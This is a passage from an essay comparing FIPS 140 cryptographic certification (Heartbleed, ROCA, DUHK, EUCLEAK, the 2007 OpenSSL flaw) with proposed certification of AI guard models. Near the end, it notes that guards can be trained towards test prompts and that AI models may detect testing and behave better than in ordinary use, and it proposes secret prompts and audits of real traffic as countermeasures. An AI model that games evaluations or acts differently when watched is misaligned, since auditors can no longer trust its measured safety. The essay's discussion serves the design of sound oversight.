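Some people concluded instead that certification had protected its users. On 11 April 2014, a member of a network operators' mailing list suggested that federal contractors had probably escaped Heartbleed because none of the affected OpenSSL versions was certified. He believed that the last certified version was 0.9.8j, from an older branch with no heartbeat code. Herrin (2014), in *NSA Said to Have Used Heartbleed Bug for Years*, replied that the contractors sometimes "buy Red Hat Linux off the shelf like everybody else".

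The theory was also out of date. OpenSSL's previous FIPS module worked with the 0.9.8 branch, so anyone who stayed with it avoided Heartbleed. The module that received certificate #1747 worked with version 1.0.1, which contained the bug. An agency that had waited for the new module, perhaps because it needed TLS 1.2 or Android support, could therefore have moved from a safe version to a vulnerable one while following the rules.

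Many users with no interest in FIPS avoided Heartbleed because they were slow to upgrade. Tighe (2014), in *SA SSL VPN vulnerable to Heartbleed?*, relayed Juniper's statement about Junos, the operating system for its network equipment. Releases before 13.3 used OpenSSL 0.9.8 and were safe, while releases from 13.3 on used 1.0.1 and had the bug.

Heartbleed seems to have done fairly little harm to federal agencies. Homeland Security officials announced on 11 April, in the White House's *Reaction on "Heartbleed"* (2014), that the government's core public websites were not exposed. The IRS and the agency that runs Medicare gave similar assurances to FCW (2014), a magazine about government technology. Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016) concluded that the government had "largely managed to avoid significant fallout". None of these sources attributed the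 outcome to FIPS or to older versions of OpenSSL.

But Heartbleed did affect federal agencies. Larry Zelvin, a Homeland Security official, told a congressional subcommittee that his team had scanned about 15.5 million federal internet addresses and found 270 cases of Heartbleed, as ExecutiveGov reported. The number may have been higher on the day of the disclosure, since some agencies could have patched their servers before they were scanned. The team first had to arrange permission with more than 100 agencies, according to DHS's *National Cybersecurity Assessment and Technical Services (NCATS) Year-End Engagement Report 2014* (2015).

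The 270 cases cannot show whether agencies did better than everyone else, because most of the 15.5 million addresses probably had no secure web server. In Canada, whose government runs the CMVP jointly with the United States, the tax agency took its website offline weeks before the filing deadline because of the bug's potential impact.

Staying on an old version is also an unreliable defence, because it protects users only from bugs introduced after that version. By July 2016, OpenSSL had a much-improved version 1.1, but that version had no validated module, and Route Fifty reported that federal systems could not legally use it.

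### The claim that survives

Heartbleed would have reached almost as many websites if FIPS 140 had never existed. OpenSSL was free, the most popular web servers relied on it, and the bug was in code that the certificate did not cover. The federal rule may have added a little exposure by bringing OpenSSL into products such as Juniper's FIPS clients and by taking up some of its developers' time.

The narrower claim that a flaw inside a validated module could affect many vendors at once does hold up, because the cost of validation gives them a strong reason to share a module. Heartbleed is a poor example of this risk, but the risk is realistic, because the validated OpenSSL module had a flaw of its own in 2007, as LinuxSecurity's *Flaws Found in OpenSSL Encryption Module* reported.

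The same confusion could arise with guard models. If one free model is already popular when a government starts to require certificates, people may later blame the certificates for a dependence that existed before them. To measure how much the rule added to that dependence, the government would need to record which products used which models before the rule took effect.

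## Deciding what the certificate covers

Anyone who designs a certification scheme has to choose the module boundary before writing any tests. A narrow boundary makes the module easier to test, and most bugs fall outside it, where they don't affect the certificate. But it also leaves most of the product unexamined, so a server could run a validated module and still be vulnerable to Heartbleed.

The OpenSSL FIPS module of that period had a very narrow boundary. Its security policy, which sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* reproduces, defines that boundary as a single compiled file. Because the boundary contained so little, OpenSSL could keep extending the certificate to new systems. A later version of the policy numbers the tested platforms up to 111, with a few gaps. The certificate has 27 validation dates after the first, the last in April 2018. None falls between 20 December 2013 and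 27 June 2014, so OpenSSL fixed Heartbleed in April 2014 without changing the certificate. If the certificate had covered the whole library, users might have had to choose between fixing their servers and keeping them validated.

A certificate also has conditions. Besides the strict rules for building that module, NIST set rules for installing and starting it, and any deviation made it non-compliant. For the later FIPS provider, NIST's *Certificate #4282* applies only "when operated in FIPS mode" and gives no assurance of the minimum strength of the keys the module generates. The random data for those keys comes from outside the module's boundary, so a validated module can still produce guessable keys if the surrounding system supplies poor randomness.

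### How many flaws fall inside

OpenSSL publishes a table of its CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) since version 3.0 and marks whether each one affects the FIPS module. In August 2026 the table listed 87 CVEs, with 77 marked "no", nine "yes" and one "maybe". One of the nine marked "yes" affects only the version 3.6 module, which has no certificate. Counting the "maybe", at most nine of the 87 flaws, or about 10%, affected a validated module.

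Two of the flaws inside the boundary could reveal secret information to an attacker who measured how long the module's calculations took. Two others could make the module spend a very long time checking an oversized public key. Another flaw, from 2026, could leak leftover contents of memory.

If the current module is about one-sixth the size of OpenSSL, as Wheeler estimated for the old one, it has fewer known flaws for its size than the rest of the library. Laboratory testing may be part of the reason. But the module also contains mature code that changes slowly, and researchers may have looked harder for flaws elsewhere, so we cannot tell from the table how much the testing helped.

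OpenSSL kept finding flaws outside the boundary after August. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, announced nine that were not yet in the table. stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, a page that collects OpenSSL's own descriptions, lists 14 more from 29 September and five from 10 November. OpenSSL marked all 28 as having no FIPS impact. Sorting them by the part of the library at fault gives this result:

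| Where the flaw was | Flaws | Why the module was unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| QUIC, a newer protocol for web connections | 9 | The code is outside the boundary |
| TLS and DTLS | 5 | The code is outside the boundary |
| Certificate handling and encrypted messages | 7 | The code is outside the boundary |
| Algorithms that FIPS does not approve | 5 | The module does not include them |
| Elliptic-curve cryptography | 2 | The module rejects the dangerous input or uses different code |

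FIPS gave users some protection from the seven flaws in the last two rows, because a product that does all its cryptography in the module never runs the faulty code. It made no difference for the other 21 flaws, as with Heartbleed.

One of those 21 resembles Heartbleed. A program sending a long DTLS handshake message sometimes has to pause partway because the network cannot accept more data. If a timer then triggered the resending of an earlier message, OpenSSL started reading that message from the point it had reached in the paused one instead of from the beginning. It could read past the end of the stored data and send whatever was in memory there to the other side, unencrypted. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reported no known attacks. More than 12 years after Heartbleed, the message-handling code could still leak memory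 and was still not covered by the certificate.

Version 4.1.1 fixed 16 flaws, as Linuxiac's *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on 1 December. Five were the November flaws in the table above, so the other 11 bring the total since version 3.0 to 126.

In its table, OpenSSL also marked two older flaws "no", but only because they affect types of processor that the validation did not include. The "no" should not reassure anyone who runs the module on one of those processors.

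### The startup code under a validated device

Software outside the boundary can also undermine the module. Ryan Hurst, who collected the FIPS 140-3 certificate records, searched the security policies for dependencies on such software. In Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, he reports that validated modules repeatedly rely on startup code, operating systems and update software that no one examined as part of the validation.

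His main example is U-Boot, a free program that starts many embedded devices. In some validated devices, U-Boot checks that the device's own software is genuine before running it. To do this, it has to:

1. read the structure of the software image;
2. work out which bytes the signature covers;
3. compute a digest, a short fingerprint of those bytes;
4. check the signature against the digest;
5. decide what to run.

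Standard cryptography handles only the third and fourth steps. The other steps are ordinary code that has to process a file an attacker may have written. The security firm Binarly found previously unknown flaws in this part of U-Boot, though the cryptography was sound. An attacker who can get past the check might replace the software on a device whose cryptographic module passed every test.

A buyer can't tell from the certificate whether a particular device has the flaws. One security policy identifies the device's startup program only as "CNN35XX-UBOOT-4.03-03". The name shows that the vendor uses some version of U-Boot, but not which original version it started from, what it changed or whether it added later fixes.

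Hurst says that several modules depend on U-Boot but not how many, and he does not demonstrate an attack on any validated device. He discloses that he advises Binarly. His evidence shows that the dependency exists, but not how often it is dangerous.

### How buyers misread a certificate

According to Hurst, buyers typically check that a product has a certificate and look no further. This is his impression from years of working with certification programmes, and he offers no survey to support it. It is plausible, though, because purchasing forms often contain a yes-or-no question about the product, which buyers answer using a certificate for one part of it. The exclusions are in the security policy, which ran to 40 pages for the Heartbleed-era module.

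Even careful readers can be unsure what a certificate covers. After OpenSSL received certificate #4282, a user called Tom.III pointed out on a mailing list that it named version 3.0.0 of the module, while the library had reached 3.0.7. He asked whether he could use the two together, and whether any of the bugs fixed in between had affected the module. He could not have worked out the second answer from the certificate, but OpenSSL now has a table that lists 13 flaws fixed in versions 3.0.1 to 3.0.7, with 12 marked "no" and one "maybe" for whether they affected the module.

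A new scheme could avoid some of this confusion by printing the main exclusions on the certificate, next to the product's name. In 2014, a buyer would have learned more about Heartbleed from "Does not cover TLS" than from the word "validated". The scheme could also publish a table like OpenSSL's from the beginning, so users learn quickly whether a new flaw is inside the boundary.

### Drawing the boundary around a guard model

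A guard model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They affect whether a chatbot blocks a harmful request, but so do at least four other things. A certificate that covers only the file of weights, which is the obvious boundary, is therefore little evidence of how the guard will perform.

| Part | What can go wrong if the certificate leaves it open |
|---|---|
| Weights | A vendor compresses the model to save memory, and some verdicts change |
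| Written policy, the list of what the guard should flag | A customer deletes a category, and the guard allows requests it flagged in testing |
| Decision threshold | A customer raises it to reduce false alarms, and more harmful requests get through |
| Languages | Users write in a language that the laboratory never tested |
| What the application does with the verdict | The application records the verdict but shows the answer anyway |

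The threshold matters because many guards produce a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose a guard scores a request 0.7, where 1 means certainly harmful. An application with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the request, and one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it through. The developers of both applications could truthfully say that they use the same certified weights.

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, a free guard model from 2024 that now has a successor, shows how much published scores can leave out. The model covers 14 categories of harm and eight languages, and Meta measured its accuracy on an internal test set built around its own categories. The card explains how to turn the model's output into a score and apply a threshold. A buyer can't rely on Meta's figures if its customers speak an unsupported language such as Japanese, or if it uses a different policy or threshold. The figures also don't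 show what happens in an application that checks users' requests but not the chatbot's answers.

The first four parts in the table belong inside the boundary because a laboratory can test them together without knowing which product will use the guard. But customers will want to change the policy and the threshold, so a certificate for only one combination might be useless to many of them. The scheme could approve a few named combinations, much as a FIPS certificate lists approved algorithms. A vendor could use any of these and still call the guard certified, but would need a new test for its own combination.

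The application's behaviour is harder to include because it differs in every product, but a simple calculation shows that leaving it out is the most dangerous choice.

### A 95% guard that catches 57%

Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful requests in the laboratory, but the application sends it only 60% of the traffic, perhaps typed messages but not uploaded files. The guard then catches 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of all harmful requests.

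Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 600 reach the guard, which catches 570 and misses 30. The other 400 never reach it. So 400 of the 430 failures come from the application, which the certificate does not cover.

The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Guard's catch rate | Share of traffic it sees | Share of its warnings the application acts on | Caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
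| 95% | 100% | 100% | 950 |
| 95% | 60% | 100% | 570 |
| 99% | 60% | 100% | 594 |
| 95% | 90% | 100% | 855 |
| 95% | 60% | 90% | 513 |

Improving the guard from 95% to 99% would be a considerable technical achievement, but it would stop only 24 more requests. Sending the guard 90% of the traffic would stop 285 more, with no change to the model. A scheme that certifies only the guard gives vendors a reason to improve the guard rather than send it more traffic.

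The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that harmful requests are spread evenly across the traffic. People who want to misuse a chatbot will look for a way around the guard. If they all discover that the application does not check uploaded files, the guard will catch none of their requests, even though its laboratory score is still 95%.

### What a wider boundary would cost

Certifying the whole application would probably mean revisiting the certificate more often. In OpenSSL's table, 20 releases in the 3.0 series fixed at least one listed flaw, but only seven fixed a flaw marked "yes". A certificate for the whole library would therefore have needed attention 20 times instead of seven in less than five years, or about once every three months. A typical validation takes about a year, so the certified version would nearly always have had publicly known flaws unless the scheme had a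 much faster route for small fixes.

The problem could be worse for a chatbot, since its developer may change the application every week. Each change could alter which messages reach the guard, so the certificate might be out of date before the laboratory finished its report.

A wider boundary also removes most of the savings from sharing. In the earlier example, 100 vendors could share one validation for $300,000, or pay $5 million for 100 separate ones. If the certificate covered the whole application, no two vendors could share it. The total would then be at least $5 million, and probably much more, because $50,000 was the price for a simple software module and an application has far more to test.

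A compromise is to certify the guard once and then check each product briefly. The check would measure how much of the product's traffic reaches the guard and how often the application acts on a warning, without repeating the laboratory's tests. If each check cost $5,000, which is a guess, 100 vendors would pay $500,000 for the checks and $300,000 for the shared certificate. The total of $800,000 is less than a sixth of the cost of certifying every product separately.

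The vendor would have to repeat the check when it changed how the application uses the guard, but not after every update. It would also have to publish both figures beside the guard's certificate, so that a buyer who sees "95%" and "60% of traffic" can multiply them before signing the contract.

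## Designing the tests

After defining what a certificate covers, the designers of a certification scheme must decide how laboratories will test that code. A FIPS laboratory mostly checks that a module gives the right outputs for chosen inputs, tests itself at startup and matches its documentation. These checks are good at finding wrong arithmetic and missing features but much worse at finding secrets that an attacker can guess, and several certified products have shipped with that problem.

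### What a FIPS laboratory checks

The algorithm tests come first. NIST writes a set of tests for each approved algorithm, and the laboratory runs them on the vendor's code. According to NIST's 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*, the tests exercise the formulas in the specification, so an implementation that leaves out or changes a step will fail.

The startup self-tests use the same method on a smaller scale. The module contains a few inputs and their correct outputs, and each time it starts, it processes the inputs and checks its results against those outputs. This catches a copy that has stopped working correctly since the laboratory tested it, perhaps because of a faulty processor.

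For the rest of the work, the laboratory compares the module, its documents and the standard. It checks, for example, which keys the module holds, who can use them and how the module erases them. NIST's *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, another 2011 handout, explains that the government wrote detailed test methods so that different laboratories would reach equivalent results.

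Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, described the limits of this work in a blog post written while FIPS 140-3 was still a draft, *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?* He wrote that validation confirms that a module uses approved algorithms in approved ways and comes with clear rules for its use, but does not include the rigorous code review that might find what the vendor's own developers missed. Green had taken products through validation himself and thought well of the laboratories he used, but he noted that they compete on price.

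### One known-answer test

AES, the US government's standard cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. The AES standard includes this worked example, in which each pair of characters stands for one byte:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Key | 00 01 02 03 04 05 06 07 08 09 0a 0b 0c 0d 0e 0f |
| Input | 00 11 22 33 44 55 66 77 88 99 aa bb cc dd ee ff |
| Correct output | 69 c4 e0 d8 6a 7b 04 30 d8 cd b7 80 70 b4 c5 5a |

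The laboratory tests the module by giving it the key and the input and comparing the 16 bytes it returns with the correct output. If even a single bit differs, the module fails.

One such test can miss a mistake. AES replaces bytes by looking them up in a table with 256 entries, and it makes 200 lookups to prepare a key of this size and encrypt one block. Suppose a programmer mistyped one entry. If the lookups are spread evenly over the table, the chance that a test never uses the bad entry is (255/256)<sup>200</sup>, or about 46%. The chance that ten tests with different keys and inputs all miss it is about 1 in 2,500. With hundreds of inputs, the laboratory is almost certain to find the mistake.

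More inputs of the same kind would not have found Heartbleed, because the bug had no effect on a request that stated its length correctly. Suppose the certificate had covered TLS and the laboratory had tested the heartbeat feature in this way. It would have sent the word "bird" with a stated length of 4 and expected "bird" in return. OpenSSL's faulty code would have passed this test with any word.

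To catch Heartbleed, the laboratory would have needed to send a malformed request that a correct server would ignore. This test would have taken little effort. With "bird" as the content, any stated length from 21 to 65,535 made the faulty server return memory from beyond the request. A tester who chose the length at random would have triggered the leak more than 99.9% of the time, and would then only have had to notice that the reply was far too long. A test standard should therefore include malformed inputs and specify the correct way to reject them.

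### What laboratories have found

NIST has published two sets of figures on flaws that laboratories found in products submitted for validation:

| | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules with security flaws | 80 of 164 (49%) | 61% |
| Algorithm implementations with security flaws | 88 of 332 (27%) | 8% |

Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reports the 2002 figures from a conference talk by Annabelle Lee, then director of the CMVP. The module flaws involved physical security, random numbers or key handling. Almost every product also had documentation errors.

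The 2011 figures come from the two NIST handouts, in which NIST also reported that vendors corrected the flaws during testing. NIST concluded that without the programme, an agency buying cryptography would more likely than not have got a faulty product.

The figures don't fully support that conclusion. Some vendors would have found the flaws themselves before selling the product, and others may have sent the laboratory an unfinished module because they knew it would find the mistakes. NIST was also promoting its own programme, and neither set of figures separates dangerous flaws from minor ones. But even if most were minor, the figures are good evidence that testing helps, because laboratories found flaws in a large share of the products they tested and vendors fixed them before federal agencies bought the products.

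The share of flawed algorithm implementations fell by more than two-thirds between the two reports, while the share of flawed modules rose. NIST may have counted differently in the two years. One plausible explanation is that vendors learned to run the algorithm tests before hiring a laboratory, since anyone can check arithmetic against a known answer. Checking their own designs for managing keys is harder.

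### Four flaws that reached certified products

Testing failed in different ways in four well-known cases:

| Flaw | Cause | Scale | Time undetected | What went wrong in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon's chips chose the primes for RSA keys from a small, patterned set | At least tens of millions of devices | About five years or more | Tests did not look for it |
| DUHK | Random-number generators used a fixed key | 12 vendors described fixed keys; over 25,000 vulnerable Fortinet devices were visible online | More than seven years at Fortinet | Testers missed it in the documents |
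| EUCLEAK | The time a chip took to make a signature depended on a secret number | Every Infineon security chip that ran the company's cryptographic library, as far as is known | 14 years | Evaluators missed it about 80 times |
| YubiKey FIPS | Startup self-tests left predictable data where the device expected random data | Two firmware versions; the maker gave no count | Not public | A required test helped cause it |

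Three of the four concern random numbers or keys made from them. A known-answer test needs a predictable output, but random numbers are meant to be unpredictable.

### ROCA: a pattern that no single key revealed

Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplied a library that generated RSA keys on chips in identity cards, laptops and login devices. Some of the devices had certificates under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that both secret primes in every key from the library had the form

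p = k × M + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M),

where "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. The number M is the product of the first 39 or more primes, and it is the same for all keys of a given size. Only k and a vary.

A small example shows why this is dangerous. Let M be 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but powers of 65537 leave only 12: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. A library that used the formula with this M would miss about three-quarters of the possible primes.

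The real M is much larger, so the loss is much worse. For the smallest keys, each prime was 256 bits long but contained only 99 bits of randomness. An attacker could use the known structure to recover the primes from the public key alone. The researchers estimated that this would take at most 141 years on one processor core for the common 2,048-bit keys. An attacker could divide the work among many rented machines, which at the time would have cost at most about $40,000 per key, and half that on average.

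The researchers looked up the keys of 130,152 randomly selected Estonian citizens and found that 71,417 had the flaw. The security chips in 10 of the 41 laptop models they examined had it too. The faulty code dated from 2012 at the latest, and the researchers reported the flaw to Infineon in February 2017.

Each key had two prime factors and could encrypt and sign, so a laboratory that tested keys one at a time had no reason to reject any of them. The pattern appeared only across many keys. The researchers had no access to the library's code and found the flaw by studying the remainders of a large number of keys, much as they had estimated OpenSSL's share of the web. A laboratory could have generated a million keys on a test device and studied them the same way.

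FIPS may have contributed slightly to Infineon's mistake. The standard's requirements on the neighbours of each prime, p − 1 and p + 1, are one reason to construct primes by formula instead of picking them at random. The researchers thought Infineon more likely wanted to generate keys faster.

Common Criteria evaluators give a product extra credit if attackers would find its design hard to obtain. Nemec and colleagues also argue that rewarding secrecy in this way delays the discovery of flaws while more faulty devices go on sale. ROCA supports their argument, but publishing code doesn't guarantee that flaws will be found quickly. The code containing the Heartbleed bug was public for two years before anyone reported it.

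### DUHK: a warning in the vendors' own documents

Until 2016, NIST approved a random-number generator called X9.31. The version based on AES uses a secret key K and a stored secret V, and it produces each random block in three steps:

1. encrypt the current time with K to get an intermediate value, I;
2. combine I with V and encrypt the result with K to get the random output;
3. combine the output with I and encrypt again with K to get the next V.

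The key K stays the same throughout. Someone who knows K and can guess the time can run the steps backwards from an output to find V, then predict later outputs, including those the device uses to make its encryption keys. Cryptographers pointed this out in 1998, but NIST's description of the generator never specified how to create K.

To find vendors that had put the same fixed key in every device, Cohney, Green and Heninger read the security policies that vendors must publish (*Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, 2018). Of 288 vendors with a certified X9.31 generator, 161 explained where the key came from, and 12 of those described a fixed key. One wrote "hard-coded in the module" and another "statically stored in the code". Laboratories and the CMVP had approved all of these documents.

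The researchers confirmed the flaw in Fortinet's products but could not examine any other vendor's software. Cisco agreed with their reading of its document but could no longer find the source code. BeCrypt, another of the 12, replied that the fixed key in its module was only for self-tests. The number of vulnerable vendors may be lower than 12, but it could also be higher, because 127 vendors had not explained where their key came from.

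Fortinet's fixed key was an example value from NIST's own test suite. The paper does not explain how it got into the product, but code that copied the example would have passed the known-answer test because its arithmetic was correct. Knowing the key, the researchers could recover the generator's secret state in under a second by guessing the timestamp, which took nearly 8 million guesses on average. Green (2017), in *Attack of the week*, called this "a fairly absurd vulnerability". The flaw had been in Fortinet's software since February 2009, and the researchers reported it in October 2016.

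Testing from the outside could not have revealed the fixed key, because the outputs look random to anyone who does not know the key. The laboratories' best chance of finding it was to read the documents. When the researchers asked what had gone wrong, NIST mentioned the workload and skill of laboratory staff, and the conflict of interest created when vendors pay the laboratories.

NIST responded by automating more of the testing. Faster known-answer tests would not have helped here, but even a simple search of the vendors' documents might have, because five of the 12 vendors had used some form of the words "static" or "hard-coded".

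### EUCLEAK: 80 evaluations and one blind spot

To make an ECDSA signature, a common kind of digital signature, a chip does a calculation on a secret number that it uses only once. On Infineon's chips, the time this calculation took depended on the number. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that an attacker could hold a probe near the chip for a few minutes, record its electromagnetic signals and later calculate the private key. The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a popular login device made by Yubico.

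The danger to most users is small because the attacker needs the device itself, costly equipment and considerable skill. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, which still protect them against fake login pages.

The code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations in 14 years, at a high assurance level. In these evaluations, laboratories try to break into the chip, and they were supposed to look for weaknesses like this timing flaw. A FIPS laboratory that checked only outputs would not have looked for it.

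If each of the 80 evaluations had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would be 0.95<sup>80</sup>, or less than 2%. So either each evaluation had a much smaller chance, or the evaluators tended to miss the same things. Both were probably true to some extent. The evaluations covered the same library, and Roche believes that nobody had previously demonstrated this attack on this form of the calculation. A buyer who sees a long list of certificates for one component should not count each as an independent examination.

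### The YubiKey that was weaker because of its self-tests

Yubico sells a separate FIPS series of YubiKeys to customers who need a validated module. In 2019 it announced a flaw that affected only that series. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), the self-tests that ran when a user plugged in the device left predictable data in memory meant for random values. The first operations after startup used this data until it ran out.

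Up to 80 of the 256 bits in the secret one-time number used for an ECDSA signature could be predictable. An attacker who collected several such signatures might be able to work out the private key. Yubico found the problem itself in March 2019 and knew of no attacks.

An agency that followed the federal rule therefore got a weaker device than an ordinary customer did. The requirement was only part of the cause, because FIPS did not force Yubico to reuse the memory carelessly. But code that a vendor adds for the certificate can contain bugs, as also happened with OpenSSL's FIPS module in 2007. Laboratories should examine a product in the state customers use it in, just after the self-tests finish.

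Outside researchers found ROCA, DUHK and EUCLEAK, and Yubico found its own flaw. Laboratories may also find serious problems, but a flaw that a vendor fixes during testing doesn't get a name or a research paper. The four cases still show that a scheme needs people who are free to look for flaws that are not on the laboratory's list.

### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Standard safety benchmarks are the closest thing AI has to a FIPS test suite. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released the first version of one, AILuminate, in December 2024. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, such as violent crime and child exploitation. Other AI models classify each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. The chatbot then receives one of five grades, based mainly on how its share of unacceptable answers compares with that of reference models.

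Testing every system with the same prompts and the same judge brings some of the comparability that NIST wanted from its laboratories. A buyer can at least tell which system did better on that test. If every developer instead chooses its own prompts and its own definition of harm, the buyer learns little when one company reports 97% and another 94%.

AILuminate tests a whole chatbot. To test a guard model separately, a laboratory would need a set of requests that people had already labelled as allowed or not. It would then count how many harmful requests the guard caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. Both counts are necessary because a guard that flagged everything would catch every harmful request but also flag every harmless one.

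### Where the comparison with a cipher breaks down

AES has one correct output for each key and input, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question. A question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could come from a worried parent or from someone at risk of self-harm.

These disagreements can change a score a lot. Suppose a laboratory tests a guard with 1,000 requests, of which 100 are contested. The guard labels 882 of the other 900 correctly and flags all the contested ones. It scores 98.2% if the laboratory labelled the contested requests as harmful, but 88.2% if it labelled them as harmless. The scheme should publish the policy behind its labels and report the contested cases separately. Even then, the certificate can only confirm that the guard follows that policy, and a buyer may think the policy is wrong.

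Every guard will also make some mistakes. A laboratory can fail a cipher for one wrong bit, but for guards the scheme has to set an acceptable error rate and use enough test requests to measure it. If a guard catches 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, its true rate on similar requests is probably between about 93.5% and 96.5%. If those requests are divided equally among eight languages, the uncertainty for each language is almost four percentage points in either direction, so a guard could be meaningfully worse in one language without the laboratory being able to prove it.

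The AES example above is as good a test now as when NIST published it, but requests to chatbots change as new slang, news events and products alter what people ask and how they ask it. A guard can therefore get worse even if its weights stay the same. The laboratory would have to collect new requests regularly and retest certified guards, perhaps every few months. The certificate should show the date of the latest test.

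Developers can also train a guard towards the test. A programmer who keeps correcting an AES implementation until it passes every known-answer test will almost certainly end up with a correct one, but a developer who trains a guard on the test's prompts may only teach it to recognise those prompts. AILuminate's designers kept some of their prompts secret for this reason. A laboratory could do the same, run the guard on its own computers so that the developer never sees the secret prompts, and compare the guard's scores on the secret and public sets. A guard that scores 97% on the public set and 88% on the secret one has probably learned to recognise the public prompts.

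Outsiders can't check secret prompts for mistakes. The laboratory could reduce this problem by replacing the prompts regularly and publishing the old ones.

An AI model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use, so its score would overstate its safety. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, draws on 25 expert interviews and warns that AI systems may become harder to audit before release, when a laboratory would test them.

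Cryptographers have a milder form of this problem. Cohney and colleagues noted that a flaw in a random-number generator might not show up in a test mode that runs different code from the product. A small guard that only assigns a label probably has little ability to tell a test from real use, and no obvious reason to behave differently. The risk is more serious for a guard built on a large model that reasons before it answers. In either case, the laboratory could check a sample of the guard's verdicts on real traffic, with users' personal details removed, and compare the error rate with the one it measured in testing.

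A fixed benchmark is still worth having because it is cheap and catches obvious failures. The scheme should also pay for open-ended research like that which uncovered ROCA and DUHK. In the earlier example, certifying a shared guard and checking 100 products cost $800,000. Adding 10% would provide $80,000 to reward outsiders who find flaws. The money would come from the scheme so that the vendor under test does not choose or pay the people looking for flaws.

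## Fixing or replacing a certified component

Fixing a flaw in a certified component means changing the code, but the certificate covers only the old code. Under FIPS 140, even a one-line fix produces a new, unvalidated module. The vendor can either ship the fix without a certificate or keep the certificate and the flaw. OpenSSL avoided this choice with Heartbleed because the bug was outside the validated module, but in 2007 it had a flaw inside a validated module.

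### The 2007 flaw

The flaw, CVE-2007-5502, was in the random-number generator of version 1.1.1 of the OpenSSL FIPS module. The module loaded a fixed key and seed into the generator for its self-test and should then have replaced them with fresh random values. OpenSSL (2007) explained that a coding error in the self-test prevented this. The generator kept using the test values, with the date and time as its only new input.

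As with DUHK, an attacker who could guess the time might work out a program's keys. If the clock counted microseconds and the attacker knew the second in which a program made its first key, there would be only a million times to try, which takes a computer moments. The flaw affected only programs that turned on FIPS mode, so customers who followed the federal rule were worse off than everyone else.

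Geoff Lowe of Secure Computing reported the flaw on 7 November 2007 to the Open Source Software Institute, which held the module's certificate. OpenSSL's developers wrote a one-line fix in 15 minutes, but getting it approved could take four to six months. *When Worlds Collide* (Proffitt, 2007) bases this account on Steve Marquess's description. He worked for the institute at the time.

Under FIPS 140-2, each algorithm inside the module had a second boundary around it, and changes within that boundary took much longer to approve. To find a quicker way, the developers wrote one patch that corrected the generator itself and another that worked around the error without changing the generator's code. The institute sent the workaround to the testing laboratory as a minor change.

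The plan failed because of another bug, in a different self-test. It was harmless and the developers had long known about it, but it broke the FIPS rules. The CMVP wanted both bugs fixed together, but the developers could not fix the harmless one from outside the algorithm boundary. Meanwhile, the CMVP declared the generator non-compliant. Almost every program that uses cryptography needs random numbers, so Marquess told users that the CMVP had "effectively revoked" the whole validation. Metzger forwarded his message to a cryptography mailing list in *Flaws in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module* (2007).

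A vendor that installed either patch protected its customers but no longer had a validated module, while one that did not patch kept the dangerous generator and, from early December, had no usable validation either. OpenSSL officially advised waiting for an approved version, but it still published the patches as text files that vendors could copy into their own code.

Proffitt wrote that "dozens, if not hundreds" of vendors faced this choice, but gave no list. Private-label modules make the true number hard to establish. Marquess expected the CMVP to take similar action against products derived from the module.

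On 3 December Marquess hoped for approval in as little as a couple of weeks. A few days later the CMVP promised to put the fix on a "fast track", which he took to mean about a week. sec-certs dates the fixed module's certificate, #918, to 29 February 2008. That was 114 days after Lowe's report and 92 days after OpenSSL made the flaw public.

Programming took almost none of that time. According to the revision history in the fixed module's security policy, OpenSSL (2008), the developers added new algorithm certificate numbers on 4 December, so they had repeated the algorithm tests within a week of announcing the flaw. The rest of the testing, the paperwork and the review took the other 12 weeks.

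The delay also gave vendors a reason to hide flaws. John Weathersby, the institute's director, told Proffitt that another vendor had found a bug in a validated open-source product earlier that year and hidden it for months while the CMVP considered the fix. That vendor kept its certificate and its sales. OpenSSL disclosed its flaw after 22 days and lost its validation. A certification scheme that withdraws certificates within days but takes months to restore them will discourage vendors from reporting flaws.

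### Known flaws in validated code

OpenSSL still has this problem on a smaller scale. Its CVE table includes five flaws inside the module boundary that the developers fixed after version 3.1.2, the version covered by certificate #4985. Three of them were already public when the CMVP issued that certificate in March 2025.

OpenSSL gives a workaround for each of the five. For example, a program can avoid leaking leftover memory by checking the other side's public key before using it. For a timing flaw in ECDSA signatures, the workaround is to avoid making such signatures with the module where an attacker could be running in the same data centre. These workarounds preserve the certificate because they leave the module unchanged. But every vendor has to apply them separately, and some will never read the table.

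In Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, Ryan Hurst reports that 324 of the 415 validated modules he examined, or 78%, had no recorded public update after their first validation. He concludes that users of validated products run old software and are years behind even "in the best case".

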